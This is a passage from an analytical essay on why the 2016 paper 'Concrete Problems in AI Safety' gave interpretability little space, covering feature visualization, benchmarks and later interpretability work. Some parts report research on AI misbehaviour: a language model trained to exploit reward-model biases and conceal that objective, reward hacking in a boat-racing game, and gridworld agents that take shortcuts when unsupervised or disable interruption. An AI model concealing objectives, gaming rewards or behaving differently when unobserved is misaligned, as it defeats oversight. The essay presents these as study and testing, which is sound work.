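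To check their interpretation of the network, they edited it so that it would no longer use the feature they had identified as a saw detector. The agent then lost 12.76 percent of levels to saws, up from 0.37 percent, while its losses to other hazards hardly changed. When they instead made the saws invisible to the unedited agent, it lost 32.2 percent of levels to them. Evidently, the edited network could still detect saws in some way that their tools had not revealed.

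Two researchers judged an average of about 20 percent of the examined features interpretable in agents trained on 100 levels, and about 84 percent in agents trained on 100,000. Hilton and colleagues propose that interpretable features tend to appear when training is varied enough, but they call the idea "highly unproven" and admit that the judges could sometimes guess which agents had trained on more levels.

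These results partly support the RL explanation. The visualization method that Olah had helped develop worked poorly on this agent, and the researchers note that it had also worked poorly on agents trained on Atari games, the standard test for RL in 2016. But they attribute the problem to simple graphics and a lack of variety, not to RL itself, and other methods did carry over. There is also no evidence that the 2016 authors had tried activation maximization on agents and given up. By 2020, the importance of RL had become a reason to study interpretability. Hilton and colleagues write that RL will probably be part of increasingly influential systems, so people need to understand how RL models might fail.

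### From game-playing agents to language models

Language models have since blurred the distinction on which the RL explanation depends, because a network that interpretability researchers study may now also be one that acts. In 2016, Amodei and colleagues used a language model as an example of a predictor that might produce offensive text while treating it as harmless. Developers still train language models first to predict text, but they usually train them further with RL, and many now let them run programs or use the web.

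Doubts about whether interpretability tools carry over to other systems have also changed. In another comment on *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, Olah listed RL as one of several common reasons for thinking that progress on vision models wouldn't extend further, along with planning, very large size and language. Someone writing a safety agenda today could still doubt that interpretability works well enough on language models, but could hardly leave it out on the grounds that it deals with systems that don't act.

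## Whether interpretability research was ready in 2016

Interpretability may have been too new in June 2016 to count as a problem that other researchers could take up. Its best-known results were about a year old, researchers disagreed about what the word meant, and nobody had a good way to measure whether a network had become easier to understand. A student who read *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* and wanted to help could have produced striking pictures, but might not have known whether this was progress.

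This argument combines two complaints, that the methods were weak and that the question was vague. The four works the 2016 paper cites under transparency are the best guide to the methods, since Olah wrote or co-wrote two of them.

### What the cited work could do

Olah's *Visualizing Representations*, from January 2015, starts with networks that have only two neurons per layer. Each layer's activity can be plotted as a point on a plane, so a reader can watch the network bend two tangled curves until a straight line separates them. Useful networks have far more neurons per layer, so Olah used t-SNE to reduce their activity to two dimensions. Zahavy and colleagues later used the same method on Atari agents.

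Olah tried this on a network that translated English into French. One part of the network turned an English sentence into a list of numbers, and another part wrote the French from that list. On Olah's map, sentences that began with the same word mostly lay close together, which surprised him. He suggested that the first word might matter most at that moment, because the network was about to write the first word of the translation, or that later words might be easier because the network already had the word before. He thought that many models held surprises like this, and that researchers missed them because visualization was inconvenient.

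Yosinski and colleagues made it easier to see how neurons respond by releasing free software with *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization*. The software shows the response of every neuron in an image classifier to live webcam video. By moving around in front of the camera, they found a part of the network that responded to human and animal faces, although none of the network's 1,000 categories was a face. When the camera showed a person but no object from those categories, the network gave no category a high probability, as they had expected. But camera noise alone changed the probabilities a lot, while much of the activity in earlier layers stayed steady.

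### How activation maximization works

The other three cited works all use activation maximization. *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (2019) describes a precedent for the idea in neuroscience. In the 1950s, Hubel and Wiesel showed images to a cat while recording from its visual cortex, and found a cell that responded to edges.

A researcher could do the same with an artificial neuron by searching a large collection of photographs for the ones that excite it most. But photographs contain many things at once. Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2016) point out in *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks* that if a neuron responds to a photograph of a lawn mower on grass, the photograph doesn't show whether the grass matters. If a program instead builds an image from scratch to excite the neuron, and grass appears in it, the researcher has better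 reason to think the neuron responds to grass.

Yosinski and colleagues searched for the image x that maximized a(x) − R(x), where a(x) is the neuron's response and R(x), called the regularization term, is the penalty for looking unnatural. In their network, x was 227 by 227 pixels in three colors, or about 155,000 numbers.

To decide how to change the image, the program works backward through the network and computes how a small change in each pixel would affect the response. Training uses the same kind of calculation to adjust the network's settings. The program then shifts every pixel slightly in the direction that raises the response. In practice, instead of subtracting a penalty, it next makes the image a little more natural, for example by blurring it. One round is

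x ← r(x + η ∂a/∂x)

where ∂a/∂x holds the effect of each pixel on the response, η is the size of the change, and r is the correction that makes the image more natural. The program repeats this until the response is high enough or a set number of rounds has passed.

Without a correction, the program usually finds an image that strongly activates the neuron but is meaningless to people. Such images contain what Yosinski and colleagues call "hacks", such as extreme pixel values and fine repeating patterns. They can also cause a classifier to give a wrong answer with high confidence, and the 2016 paper cites a study of them in its discussion of security.

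Yosinski and colleagues used four corrections: shrinking all pixel values slightly, blurring the image, erasing the faintest pixels, and erasing the pixels that contributed least to the response. They tried 300 random combinations of settings and chose four that complemented each other. Mordvintsev and colleagues required neighboring pixels to be correlated, as they are in photographs. *Visualizing Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Using Natural Pre-Images* (2015) also credits them with shifting the image at random during the search, which makes the result sharper.

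Mordvintsev and colleagues are better known for a variant, later released as DeepDream. They gave the network an ordinary photograph, picked a layer, and amplified whatever that layer detected. If a cloud looked slightly like a bird, repeating the process made it more birdlike, until a detailed bird appeared.

Nguyen and colleagues replaced most of the handmade corrections with a second network, a generator G trained to turn a short code y into a realistic image. Their program adjusted the code instead of the pixels to maximize a(G(y)) − λ‖y‖. The last term, with λ = 0.005, slightly penalizes large codes. Because the generator can produce only certain images, most of the static never appears. Their pictures of candles, table lamps and lipsticks looked almost real.

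### The dumbbells with arms

The best evidence that interpretability research was ready in 2016 is an example in *Inceptionism*, published a year before "Concrete Problems in AI Safety". Mordvintsev and colleagues used one of their networks to generate images of dumbbells, and the dumbbells appeared with parts of a weightlifter attached. The researchers guessed that the network had perhaps never seen a dumbbell without an arm holding it.

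A network can easily make this mistake in training. It learns from photographs and their labels, and if nearly every photograph labeled "dumbbell" also shows an arm, nothing in the data indicates which of the two the label refers to. Using both may even help the network choose the right label. An ordinary test will not expose the mistake if the test photographs come from the same source, because they will have arms in them too.

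The pictures suggest two errors the network might make. It could miss dumbbells on a rack in an empty gym, and it could wrongly detect a dumbbell when a muscular arm is holding something else. Mordvintsev and colleagues don't report testing either prediction. Activation maximization finds what activates a neuron most strongly, which may include features the neuron doesn't require. A network could recognize a bare dumbbell and still respond more strongly to one with an arm. Finding out would require running the classifier on photographs of dumbbells on the floor, a test the pictures help identify.

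"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" would class this as distributional shift. Suppose the training data contains no dumbbells without arms, and the network will be used in a shop that sells them. The paper's remedy of giving more weight to training examples that resemble the new data would not help, because there are no such examples. Amodei and colleagues acknowledge that the method's estimates become extremely unreliable unless the training data and the new data are close. Activation maximization needs no data from the shop, so the designers could use it to find the problem before they put the network to use, though they would still have to collect better photographs.

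The arms in *Inceptionism* probably came from the network and not from the correction that makes images look natural, because a rule about neighboring pixels gives no reason to draw an arm. A generator that has learned from photographs is more likely to add such details itself, and Nguyen and colleagues tested for this. They trained three networks, each on 1,000 ordinary categories and 1,000 altered ones. For the altered categories, they cut the photographs into quarters and shuffled them, swapped the colors, or blurred the image. They then used the same generator on all three networks. The pictures for the altered categories showed cut-up objects, wrong colors and washed-out details, so the generator was not simply making every image look like a normal photograph.

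Another of their experiments supports drawing conclusions about the training data from a picture. Their pictures of school buses and Irish terriers often did not show a whole bus or a whole dog. Only 2 percent of the bus photographs and 4 percent of the terrier photographs in the training data did. When they moved those photographs into separate categories and trained a new network, the pictures for the new categories showed entire buses and standing dogs.

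By May 2016, the researchers had used a visualization to find a fault in one working system and had confirmed it with an ordinary test. They generated short videos for a network that classified human activities, and noticed that the frames did not follow one another smoothly, which suggested that the network ignored their order. When they shuffled the frames of a real video, the network's decision hardly changed. They proposed retraining the network to take order into account.

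### Signs of an immature field

These are only a few successes, however, and nobody knew how often the method misled people. Nguyen and colleagues write that there is "no way to rigorously measure human-interpretability", and they chose their settings by looking for the best images. They wanted recognizable pictures, but the program maximized how strongly a neuron responded, and they found no correlation between the strength of the response and how recognizable the picture was.

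*"I know it when I see it". Visualization and Intuitive Interpretability* (2017) raises a related objection. Unregularized images are often noise, so researchers add requirements that make them look natural, and those requirements are already an interpretation. The experiment with altered photographs answers this fairly well for one generator, but it doesn't show that every picture is faithful.

Researchers also didn't fully understand why they needed the corrections. One tentative explanation from Yosinski and colleagues was that neurons sensitive to fine patterns usually respond weakly, so the network gives their signals more weight, which a search over pixels then exploits. Their software also showed that a simple description of a neuron could be incomplete. One part of the network responded most strongly to dog faces, but it also responded to flowers on a blanket in front of the webcam,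 even though none of the nine training images that activated it most contained flowers.

The methods did not transfer easily between networks either. Nguyen and colleagues got their best images from the network design they had used to train their generator, and the images got worse as designs differed more from it. They called building a generator that worked well across designs an important open challenge. A researcher who wanted to inspect the newest model might have had to build new tools first.

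Interpretability was also poorly defined. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, published the same month as "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", Lipton (2016) argued that the task of interpretation "appears underspecified". Researchers wanted interpretable models for different and sometimes conflicting reasons, and many called a model interpretable without explaining why. Lipton identified two competing notions: a person might understand how the model itself works, or might receive an explanation of it afterward. He also questioned the common belief that linear models, which add up weighted inputs, are interpretable while deep networks are not.

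The dumbbell pictures are presumably explanations after the fact. They suggest what one output responds to without showing how the network computes it. Anyone trying to solve "transparency" in 2016 would have had to decide whether such explanations were enough. Amodei and colleagues cite a survey of privacy research that Lipton co-wrote but not his essay, so there is no sign that his argument influenced them.

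People working on visualization at the time also described the field as young. *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks*, also from June 2016, calls it "a very young area of research" and says that understanding learned models is an unsolved problem. In *Feature Visualization* (2017), Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert still called interpretability a young field and said that two main lines of work had begun to come together. In *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (2018), Olah and Satyanarayan described the 2015 work as "early attempts" that had led to psychedelic images.

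Olah's recollections are consistent with this. In the 2021 80,000 Hours interview *Chris Olah on working at top AI labs without an undergrad degree*, he said of his years on the problem that "a lot of the things I tried early on didn't work very well". By then, he said, he and others could read entire algorithms from a network's weights. He also described his belief that people could understand neural networks, given enough effort, as a big bet that most other researchers weren't making. If so, the bet was probably at least as unusual in 2016. A researcher may reasonably spend his own time on such a bet and still hesitate to recommend it to a whole field. But Olah was not explaining the 2016 list, and he didn't say which early projects had failed.

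This is good evidence that interpretability was immature, but it doesn't show that outsiders couldn't start working on it. Yosinski and colleagues had released their software with a trained network. The 2016 taxonomy sorted the existing methods into three classes and came with a software library for trying them. But newcomers lacked a reliable way to tell a good explanation from an attractive picture.

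### Other unfinished problems

Amodei and colleagues listed other problems even though research on them was immature. They write that little earlier work existed on side effects and reward hacking, and that their suggestions on these subjects "are preliminary ideas that have not been fully fleshed out". They also include proposals they expect to fail as stated.

For side effects, "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" first considers penalizing an agent according to how far the world has moved from its starting state. Such an agent would also try to stop changes it didn't cause, including those made by people. The paper then suggests comparing the outcome with what would have happened if the agent had done nothing. But if a robot is carrying a heavy box, suddenly doing nothing may be dangerous. Either penalty also depends on how the designers describe the world. For example, they could describe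 a spinning fan as a constant part of the room or as something that keeps the room changing.

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" also discusses penalizing "empowerment", a measure of how precisely an agent's actions can control what happens next. According to the paper, the idea would not quite work as written. A button that cuts off electricity to a million houses gives the agent only one bit of empowerment, because the agent can only press it or not. But if somebody nearby writes down everything the agent does, the agent's empowerment is as high as it can be, even if the notes affect nothing.

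Lipton's complaint about interpretability applies almost as well to side effects. Nobody had a satisfactory definition of an agent's impact on the world, and Amodei and colleagues said so while encouraging others to work on it. If weak methods and an unclear goal had been enough to exclude a problem, side effects would probably have been left out too.

Researchers could pose the side-effects problem in a toy environment without first defining a side effect. In the proposed room of vases, anyone can see whether the agent has broken one, and the delusion box offers a similar test for reward hacking. Researchers can therefore check whether even a crude solution works in that small world. Interpretability had no agreed measure, and this was a more serious problem than its youth.

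Yet work cited in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" already contained something close to a toy environment for interpretability. Nguyen and colleagues trained networks on shuffled, recolored and blurred photographs, so they knew roughly what each network had learned and could check whether the pictures their method generated showed it. They did this to defend the method and judged the results by eye, so it was not yet a challenge that others could take up. Turning it into one would have taken some imagination, but Amodei and colleagues showed that kind of imagination when they sketched tests for other problems that had mostly received theoretical attention.

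The immaturity explanation is therefore plausible in a limited form. Olah and his coauthors could have thought interpretability harder to turn into a convincing experiment than side effects, but they can't have had a general rule against subjects with preliminary ideas, and they didn't need proof that a method worked before proposing to study it. Olah, who knew the failures first-hand, may also have been more cautious about his own subject than about the others. No statement from him in 2016 supports or rules out that guess.

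### Progress since 2016

Interpretability has advanced a great deal since 2016. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Amodei recalled that the conventional wisdom for decades was that neural networks were inscrutable. He said Olah was unusual in seriously trying to understand everything inside them. He described 2014 to 2020 as an early era in which researchers studied vision models and found, for example, a car detector that responded to wheels beneath the body of a car.

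Researchers then had difficulty interpreting language models because most neurons responded to a mix of unrelated words and concepts. This happens because a network can represent more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept across several neurons. Researchers made progress by using sparse autoencoders to find combinations of neurons that correspond to clearer concepts. Amodei reports that Anthropic, the AI company he founded with Olah and others, found more than 30 million such concepts in one medium-sized model. He thought even a small model might contain a billion.

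Researchers also began to trace how these concepts work together. When a model is asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the concept of Dallas activates the concept of Texas, which combines with "capital" to produce "Austin". In another experiment, one team deliberately gave a model a fault, and several of the other teams managed to identify it, some with the help of interpretability tools. Amodei strongly expected that within five to ten years interpretability would reliably diagnose problems even in very advanced models, and said that Anthropic aimed to detect most model problems reliably by 2027.

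Since then, two leading teams have moved away from the goal of understanding everything. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, which Neel Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in December 2025, describes a turn from ambitious reverse engineering to work aimed directly at safety problems. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) announced a similar change at Anthropic. The team there had mainly wanted to break models down into understandable parts and explain how those parts produce behavior. It now gives more weight to research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

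Lindsey gives practical reasons. Newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so people may catch less by reading it. Investigators also need to know what a model was representing internally when it did something it shouldn't have, such as attacking real computer systems or trying to hide a forbidden action. Fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, but Anthropic already runs monitors based on tools that translate internal activity into text. The team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be the main defense.

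Partial understanding can evidently be useful even when complete understanding is still impossible. There was already a small example of this in 2016. Nguyen and colleagues found that the activity-recognition network ignored the order of frames, though they could not explain most of what it did.

None of this shows what the six authors thought in June 2016. They could not have known about sparse autoencoders for language models or about monitors that read a model's internal activity. If they had considered interpretability hopeless, later progress would show that they were too pessimistic, not that they had thought otherwise. If they had never considered it for the list, the difficulty of a complete account can't have been their reason for leaving it out. Amodei's 2025 essay recounts the field's history, in a way he says is colored by his own experience, and doesn't mention the choice of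 problems in the 2016 paper.

His 2017 interview with Wiblin is closer in time and more informative. In it, he expressed doubt about how people would act on knowledge of a model's internals. He returned to that doubt in 2025, asking what anyone would do with a full list of a model's concepts and circuits, and answered it with the experiment on planted faults. He had no such experiment to cite in 2017. His doubt then was about how people would use interpretability, which is not quite the same as thinking it unready for research.

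## The wish for testable problems that machine learning researchers would accept

Amodei and Olah have said several times that they wanted *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* to present problems that machine learning researchers could start testing immediately and that skeptical colleagues would accept as real. Interpretability may have seemed poorly suited to immediate testing, because researchers in 2016 had no standard way to measure how much easier a network had become to understand.

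The best evidence for this explanation is that Amodei raised the same concern about AI safety writing and transparency in his 2017 interview with Wiblin. He said he had been unhappy with how the AI safety community phrased things, because what it described didn't seem "actionable". He also questioned how knowledge of a network's parts would become "something actionable", such as correcting bad behavior. He was not explaining why the paper omitted transparency, and he called it an urgently important research area. But if he already had this doubt in 2016, he would have seen the same flaw in transparency as in the writing he hoped to improve on.

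### The proposed experiments

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" ends each of its five problem sections with suggested experiments. For side effects, it describes an experiment in which an agent has to move a block and isn't told to avoid the vases in the room. The vases would be in different places in every episode (one run of the task from start to finish) so that the agent could not memorize a safe path, and researchers could score the agent by counting broken vases. If a penalty for side effects worked there, they would try it in real environments, and eventually on applications unlike any the agent had trained for.

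To study reward hacking, researchers can attach a delusion box, which lets an agent distort its own perceptions, to any RL environment. Amodei and colleagues would prefer environments where this opportunity arises naturally, such as a physics simulation detailed enough for an agent to alter the light around it. Since researchers control the simulation, they can compare what the agent perceives with what happened.

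For scalable oversight, "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" first proposes training an agent to balance a pole when it sees its reward in only a random 10 percent of episodes. The agent succeeds if it learns nearly as fast as one that sees every reward. The baseline to beat is an agent that ignores the other 90 percent of episodes. Amodei and colleagues thought success on such a simple task "quite likely". The paper then suggests Atari games, where the agent might choose which rewards to see, for example by asking about the moments in Space Invaders when enemy ships blow up. After that, a person could supply the rewards for a harder task, such as teaching a robot to walk.

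The clearest sign that "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" favored benchmarks is its proposal for a suite of toy environments to test safe exploration. Helicopter competitions and Mars rover simulations already offered something similar, but an agent might learn the hazards of one simulation and nothing more general. Amodei and colleagues therefore wanted the suite to contain many kinds of catastrophe, with the eventual goal of a single agent design that avoids all of them. Their model was bAbI, a set of short question-answering tasks from Facebook's AI researchers, each of which tests one skill in understanding text.

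For distributional shift, the speech recognizer should be well calibrated on noisy or accented speech without losing accuracy on the original recordings. The paper doesn't specify a formula, but a common one shows how well defined the task was. A researcher sorts n transcribed words into groups by the confidence that the recognizer reports, and computes

Σ_b (n_b / n) · |acc(b) − conf(b)|

where n_b is the number of words in group b, acc(b) is the share the recognizer got right, and conf(b) is its average confidence. A recognizer that reports 95 percent confidence in every word of a noisy recording, but gets only 60 percent right, scores 0.35. A perfectly calibrated one scores 0. Two laboratories with the same recordings can compare results without first agreeing on what it means for a machine to know that it is uncertain.

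In all five cases, researchers score what a system does or how confident it claims to be. Nobody has to look inside the network.

Some of this work could begin immediately. OpenAI's announcement called the problems "very practical" and reported that some were already being added to OpenAI Gym, the laboratory's collection of tasks for RL agents. In July 2017, Amodei described two results to Wiblin. One was a case of reward hacking, in which an agent in a boat-racing game learned to circle a small lagoon full of targets because this scored more than finishing the race.

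The other result addressed scalable oversight and came from a paper that he and Christiano had written with colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind. A person watched pairs of short video clips and chose the better one in each pair. A network learned to predict those choices and supplied the agent's reward. The agent took about 10 million steps to learn an Atari game, but the person had to give feedback only a few thousand times. A person could also teach a simulated robot to do a backflip by comparing clips for about 30 minutes.

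But the other problems were less ready. Nobody had built the suite of catastrophes or the simulation with natural delusion boxes. Amodei and colleagues write that designing experiments might make reward hacking clearer, because work on it had been mostly theoretical. They evidently used "ready for experimentation today" to mean that somebody could start devising a test, and interpretability might have qualified by that standard.

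### What the authors wanted the paper to do

In the August 2016 interview that Conn published, Amodei described two kinds of existing work, the first of which was technical. He had been thinking of "four or five different problems" as ways to classify what could go wrong in a machine learning system, and he found papers on them scattered across the literature. Many dealt with one application and were older than the recent advances in neural networks. His account suggests that he was thinking in terms of types of failure before the group wrote anything, which lends some support to the idea that interpretability was left out because of the paper's sorting rule.

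The second kind of work came from outside machine learning. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, of MIRI, had been warning about machines smarter than humans. Amodei found their work thought-provoking but wanted to stay close to systems that people were already building or would build within a few years. He saw a "middle space" between the two kinds of work for general lessons about how such systems go wrong.

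Dario Amodei told Conn and Baum that his disagreement with people who worry about the far future was mostly about tactics. He wanted an "empirical feedback loop", in which a researcher suspects a problem, tests for it, learns which part of the suspicion was right, and tries again. A year later he told Wiblin that he was suspicious of work without such a loop, because people easily fool themselves. This objection applied to visualization, which researchers judged largely by eye.

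He also had in mind the many machine learning researchers who, he told Wiblin, thought AI safety was about machines that would malevolently rise up and attack their creators, or worried that talking about safety would feed such fears. He called this "a silly state of affairs". The paper's approach was to find a short-term problem that resembles the long-term one and that researchers can test now. Olah made a similar case in Google's announcement, writing that most earlier discussion had been hypothetical and speculative, and that it was essential "to ground concerns in real machine learning research".

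Amodei said the paper was received even better than he had expected. Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for AI and a prominent critic of long-term worries about AI, told a reporter that these were "the right people asking the right questions". Amodei thought critics like Etzioni had mainly objected to vagueness, and that they liked the paper because it posed problems a researcher could "actually sit down and write a paper" about.

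Others praised it for similar reasons. Krakovna (2016), in *New AI Safety Research Agenda From Google Brain*, called it a milestone in setting concrete research objectives. Holden Karnofsky of the Open Philanthropy Project, a grantmaker with four of the authors as technical advisers, recommended it to anyone who wanted a sense of whether the risks were tractable. MIRI, whose own work was far more theoretical, called it "very promising". These later reactions show that many readers noticed the paper's concreteness, but they can't show why the authors chose these problems.

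### How the authors made the list

Amodei briefly told Wiblin how the paper was written. All six authors had "thought a little bit about this problem", and they got together to write down their ideas. He didn't describe any candidate problems that they had considered and dropped.

Amodei gives a fuller account in *Building Anthropic*, a conversation among Anthropic's co-founders that the company released in 2024. He says that he and Olah decided to write down some open problems in AI safety, and to connect a subject that people usually discussed in an "abstruse, abstract way" with the machine learning of the time.

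Another co-founder then calls the paper "almost a kind of political project". This is almost certainly Olah, because Amodei has just said that Olah knows the story, and the speaker recalls talking to 20 researchers at Google Brain to build support for publishing. He says many people didn't take safety seriously then. The goal was to collect problems that people agreed were reasonable, many of them already in the literature, and to recruit credible authors from several institutions. He thinks the list "hasn't held up that well" and that these are not really the right problems, but he considers the paper an important moment as a "consensus-building exercise".

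This is the most direct testimony about how the five problems were chosen, and it supports this section's explanation better than it supports any of the other three. If the goal was agreement, a problem had to look reasonable to people who doubted the whole subject. But the speaker was remembering events from about eight years earlier, and neither he nor Amodei mentions interpretability in the exchange. He also doesn't say which problems would have been the right ones.

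His two criteria would not have excluded interpretability. It already had a literature, while little had been written about side effects and reward hacking, the paper's first two problems. The conversations at Google Brain might have changed the list if someone there had objected to a topic or proposed one, but the speaker describes them only as a way to win support for publication.

### What researchers could have scored in 2016

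In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, from early 2017, Finale Doshi-Velez and Been Kim proposed evaluating interpretability with three levels of testing. They thought researchers relied too much on their own sense of what was interpretable.

The most demanding level uses real users and a real task. Researchers might test whether doctors diagnose patients better with a model's explanations than without them. The next level uses ordinary volunteers and a simpler task. A volunteer might see an explanation and an input, then predict the model's output or say how the input would have to change to produce a different one. The least demanding level involves no people. Researchers measure a formal stand-in for interpretability, such as the depth of a decision tree (a model that reaches its answer through a series of simple questions). Doshi-Velez and Kim recommend this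 mainly where earlier tests with people have validated the stand-in.

Researchers could have used volunteers to test whether the pictures of dumbbells with arms in *Inceptionism* helped people understand the network. One group would see the pictures and another would not. Both groups would then look at new photographs, some of bare dumbbells and some of arms holding other things, and predict which ones the network would label "dumbbell". If the first group predicted more accurately, they had learned something true about the network from the pictures, and the difference in accuracy would be the score. Researchers had everything they needed for this test in June 2016. Greydanus and colleagues ran a comparable one a year later, when they asked students which of two Atari agents had the more robust strategy.

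Tests like this are slower and noisier than the experiments in the 2016 paper. A programmer can run a new agent on Atari overnight and compare its score with those of other agents. Testing a new visualization method requires new volunteers, whose answers depend on how much they already know. This disadvantage didn't rule out other topics. The later stages of the oversight experiment also depend on human judgments, and Amodei and Christiano collected thousands of them within a year.

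*AI Safety Gridworlds*, by Jan Leike, Miljan Martic, Victoria Krakovna and colleagues at DeepMind (2017), shows which problems were easiest to turn into benchmarks. It presents small grid worlds that cover eight safety problems. The agent learns from a reward, R, but researchers judge it by a second measure, R*, which it never sees. In the first four problems below, R and R* can differ, so an agent that pursues its reward may do something its designers don't want. In the other four, R and R* are the same, and the challenge is to earn the reward safely or under changed conditions.

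| Problem | What the agent faces | What the researchers measure |
|---|---|---|
| Safe interruptibility | It may be stopped on its way to a goal, and a button prevents this | Whether it leaves the button alone |
| Side effects | A box blocks its path, and the easiest push traps the box in a corner | Whether it moves the box in a way it could undo |
| Absent supervisor | A supervisor, when present, punishes a shortcut | Whether it also avoids the shortcut when the supervisor is away |
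| Reward gaming | It can collect reward without doing the task, for example by making dry tomatoes look watered | Whether it does the real task |
| Self-modification | A drink gives a small reward but makes its later moves mostly random | Whether it still reaches its goal reliably |
| Distributional shift | Lava lies in a different place after training | Whether it reaches the goal without touching the lava |
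| Adversaries | A friend, an enemy or chance decides which box holds a reward | How much reward it collects in each case |
| Safe exploration | It learns to cross an island surrounded by water | Whether it stays out of the water, even while learning |

Leike and colleagues tested two standard RL agents, and neither handled the problems satisfactorily.

"AI Safety Gridworlds" includes environments for four of the five problems from 2016, all except scalable oversight. Researchers can work out all eight measurements from what happens on the grid, without access to the agent's internals. An interpretability tool might explain why an agent took a shortcut, but it would not by itself improve the agent's score. This supports the view that the 2016 problems suited the usual form of an RL benchmark and that interpretability did not.

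In a grid world, researchers can test for the absent supervisor problem by removing the supervisor and watching what the agent does. Such a benchmark leaves out the difficulty of observing how a system behaves outside a grid world when it has correctly concluded that nobody is checking. That difficulty would give people more reason to examine what the system had learned.

### Auditing games

An auditing game, in which investigators look for a planted fault, gives interpretability a clearer test of success. According to *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, Olah's team wanted methods that would catch problems reliably, without having to "get lucky". The game also removes much of the dispute over what counts as understanding, since somebody knows the right answer in advance. But in a later review beneath the post, Daniel Filan wrote that it would be good to learn how successful the auditors had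 been.

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks, Johannes Treutlein, Trenton Bricken and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, played the game with a language model. Developers often train such models with a reward model, a second network that predicts which answers people will prefer. The researchers first trained their language model on invented documents describing biases in reward models, such as rating recipes higher when they include chocolate, even where it doesn't belong. Then they trained it to exploit some of these biases and to avoid revealing what it was doing. The model also exploited other biases that were described only in the documents. The researchers took this as evidence that it had learned a general objective of doing whatever reward models supposedly rate highly.

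Four teams then had three days to investigate the model without knowing its objective or how the researchers had trained it. Three teams found the objective using sparse autoencoders, prompts designed to make the model reveal it, and searches of the training data. The fourth team, which could only converse with the model through an ordinary interface, did not find it.

The experiment is a real test with a clear outcome, but it doesn't isolate the value of interpretability. The unsuccessful team lacked both the training data and access to the network's internals, so either gap could explain its failure. Four teams are also a small sample. This kind of game is harder to repeat than an Atari run, because investigators who have read the answer can't play again.

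A simpler auditing game, for image classifiers, was possible in 2016. Nguyen and colleagues could have given other researchers their networks trained on altered photographs, without saying what they had changed, and counted the correct guesses. Nobody seems to have proposed such a game at the time, and "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" may well have left out interpretability partly because it lacked a standard score.

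### Whether skeptics would have objected

Interpretability in 2016 seems to have been hard to test but popular. DeepDream began as a way to see what networks detect, and in the summer of 2015 people shared its pictures across the internet for fun. Studying them didn't commit anyone to a belief in dangerous superintelligence. If "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" was meant to reassure skeptical colleagues, a section on looking inside networks would have been one of the safest to include.

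Conn gave some evidence of this when she introduced the August 2016 interview. She had watched four White House events on AI that summer, where researchers often insisted that talks should cover only short-term issues, but many of the issues they raised when describing their own work concerned "control, and transparency, and bias". The people Amodei hoped to persuade were apparently willing to talk about transparency without prompting from the safety community.

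Some may have thought interpretability too ambitious, however. In *Building Anthropic*, Jared Kaplan, a physicist who co-founded Anthropic, recalls his impression that AI researchers of that period felt big visions were "very disallowed". He blames the AI winter, when earlier promises had failed and funding had dried up. Olah wrote in a comment on *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* that in 2013 many people had thought it impossible to really understand vision models. Such readers might have thought a paper naive if it promised to make networks understandable. But *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* could have asked for something smaller, such as a way to find a single fault planted in a network, just as it asked for an agent that spares vases rather than one that never does harm.

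Popularity also brought little professional reward. According to the same post, machine learning researchers earned academic credit mainly through conference papers that set a new record on a benchmark, and hiring and promotion depended on these papers. Olah helped found *Distill*, an online journal, partly so that researchers could get credit for explaining and visualizing models. A student who took up interpretability in 2016 would have had fewer obvious ways to build a career than one who took up safe exploration. Olah wrote in his comment that it took him about two more years to work out how to use DeepDream as a scientific tool.

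Interpretability later became more attractive to researchers. In a 2024 Lex Fridman Podcast transcript, Dario Amodei says that it often draws people to Anthropic, although it had no commercial use in the company's first years. He adds that other companies have since started interpretability teams. But by then the field had produced many more results than it had by 2016.

In 2018 Olah asked several machine learning researchers at leading groups what would make them care about interpretability. Almost all said that it would have to give them steps they could take to improve their models. Amodei had made nearly the same demand when he asked how knowledge of a network's parts would become actionable.

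Olah gave an example of how hard that demand was to meet. His team had found a cluster of neurons in an image network that detected three-dimensional curvature, which suggested that adding neurons there might help the network. Meanwhile, somebody else got much better results by adding layers at random and trying a dozen other changes. Researchers who could make progress that way had little need to understand their networks, even if they had nothing against doing so.

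## What the same authors put in their other research agendas

Steinhardt, Christiano, Schulman and Olah helped write other lists of what AI safety researchers should work on, and Amodei and Olah helped found a company that made interpretability part of its mission. Comparing these with *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* is a rough way to test explanations for why interpretability got so little space there.

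The four explanations predict different things. If the paper's sorting rule kept interpretability out, the same people should have included it when they sorted problems another way. If interpretability wasn't ready in 2016, it should be missing from earlier lists and become more prominent as its methods improved. If the focus on RL agents kept it out, it should appear once the authors turned to other kinds of models. If it was left out because nobody could score it, it should appear alongside a way to score it.

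### Steinhardt's 2015 essay

The 2016 paper credits informal writing by Steinhardt and Christiano with inspiring parts of it. Steinhardt wrote his essay, *Long-Term and Short-Term Challenges to Ensuring the Safety of AI Systems*, in June 2015 as a doctoral student, mainly for other researchers. He recommended five research directions, the fourth of which was transparency, and thought that "important progress can be made today" on all of them.

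He argued briefly that to the extent people can follow how an AI makes decisions, they should find it relatively easy to make sure that its effects are good. He admitted that transparency seems hard to achieve, especially in an AI that reaches decisions through a complex series of computations. He called for better techniques but didn't name any or suggest an experiment.

So at least one of the six authors thought transparency was ready for research a year before the paper, when the methods were no better. But his standard was easier to meet than the paper's. He gave no worked-out experiment for any of his research directions, and one of them, strategic assessment, includes forecasting unemployment and doing thought experiments about advanced AI.

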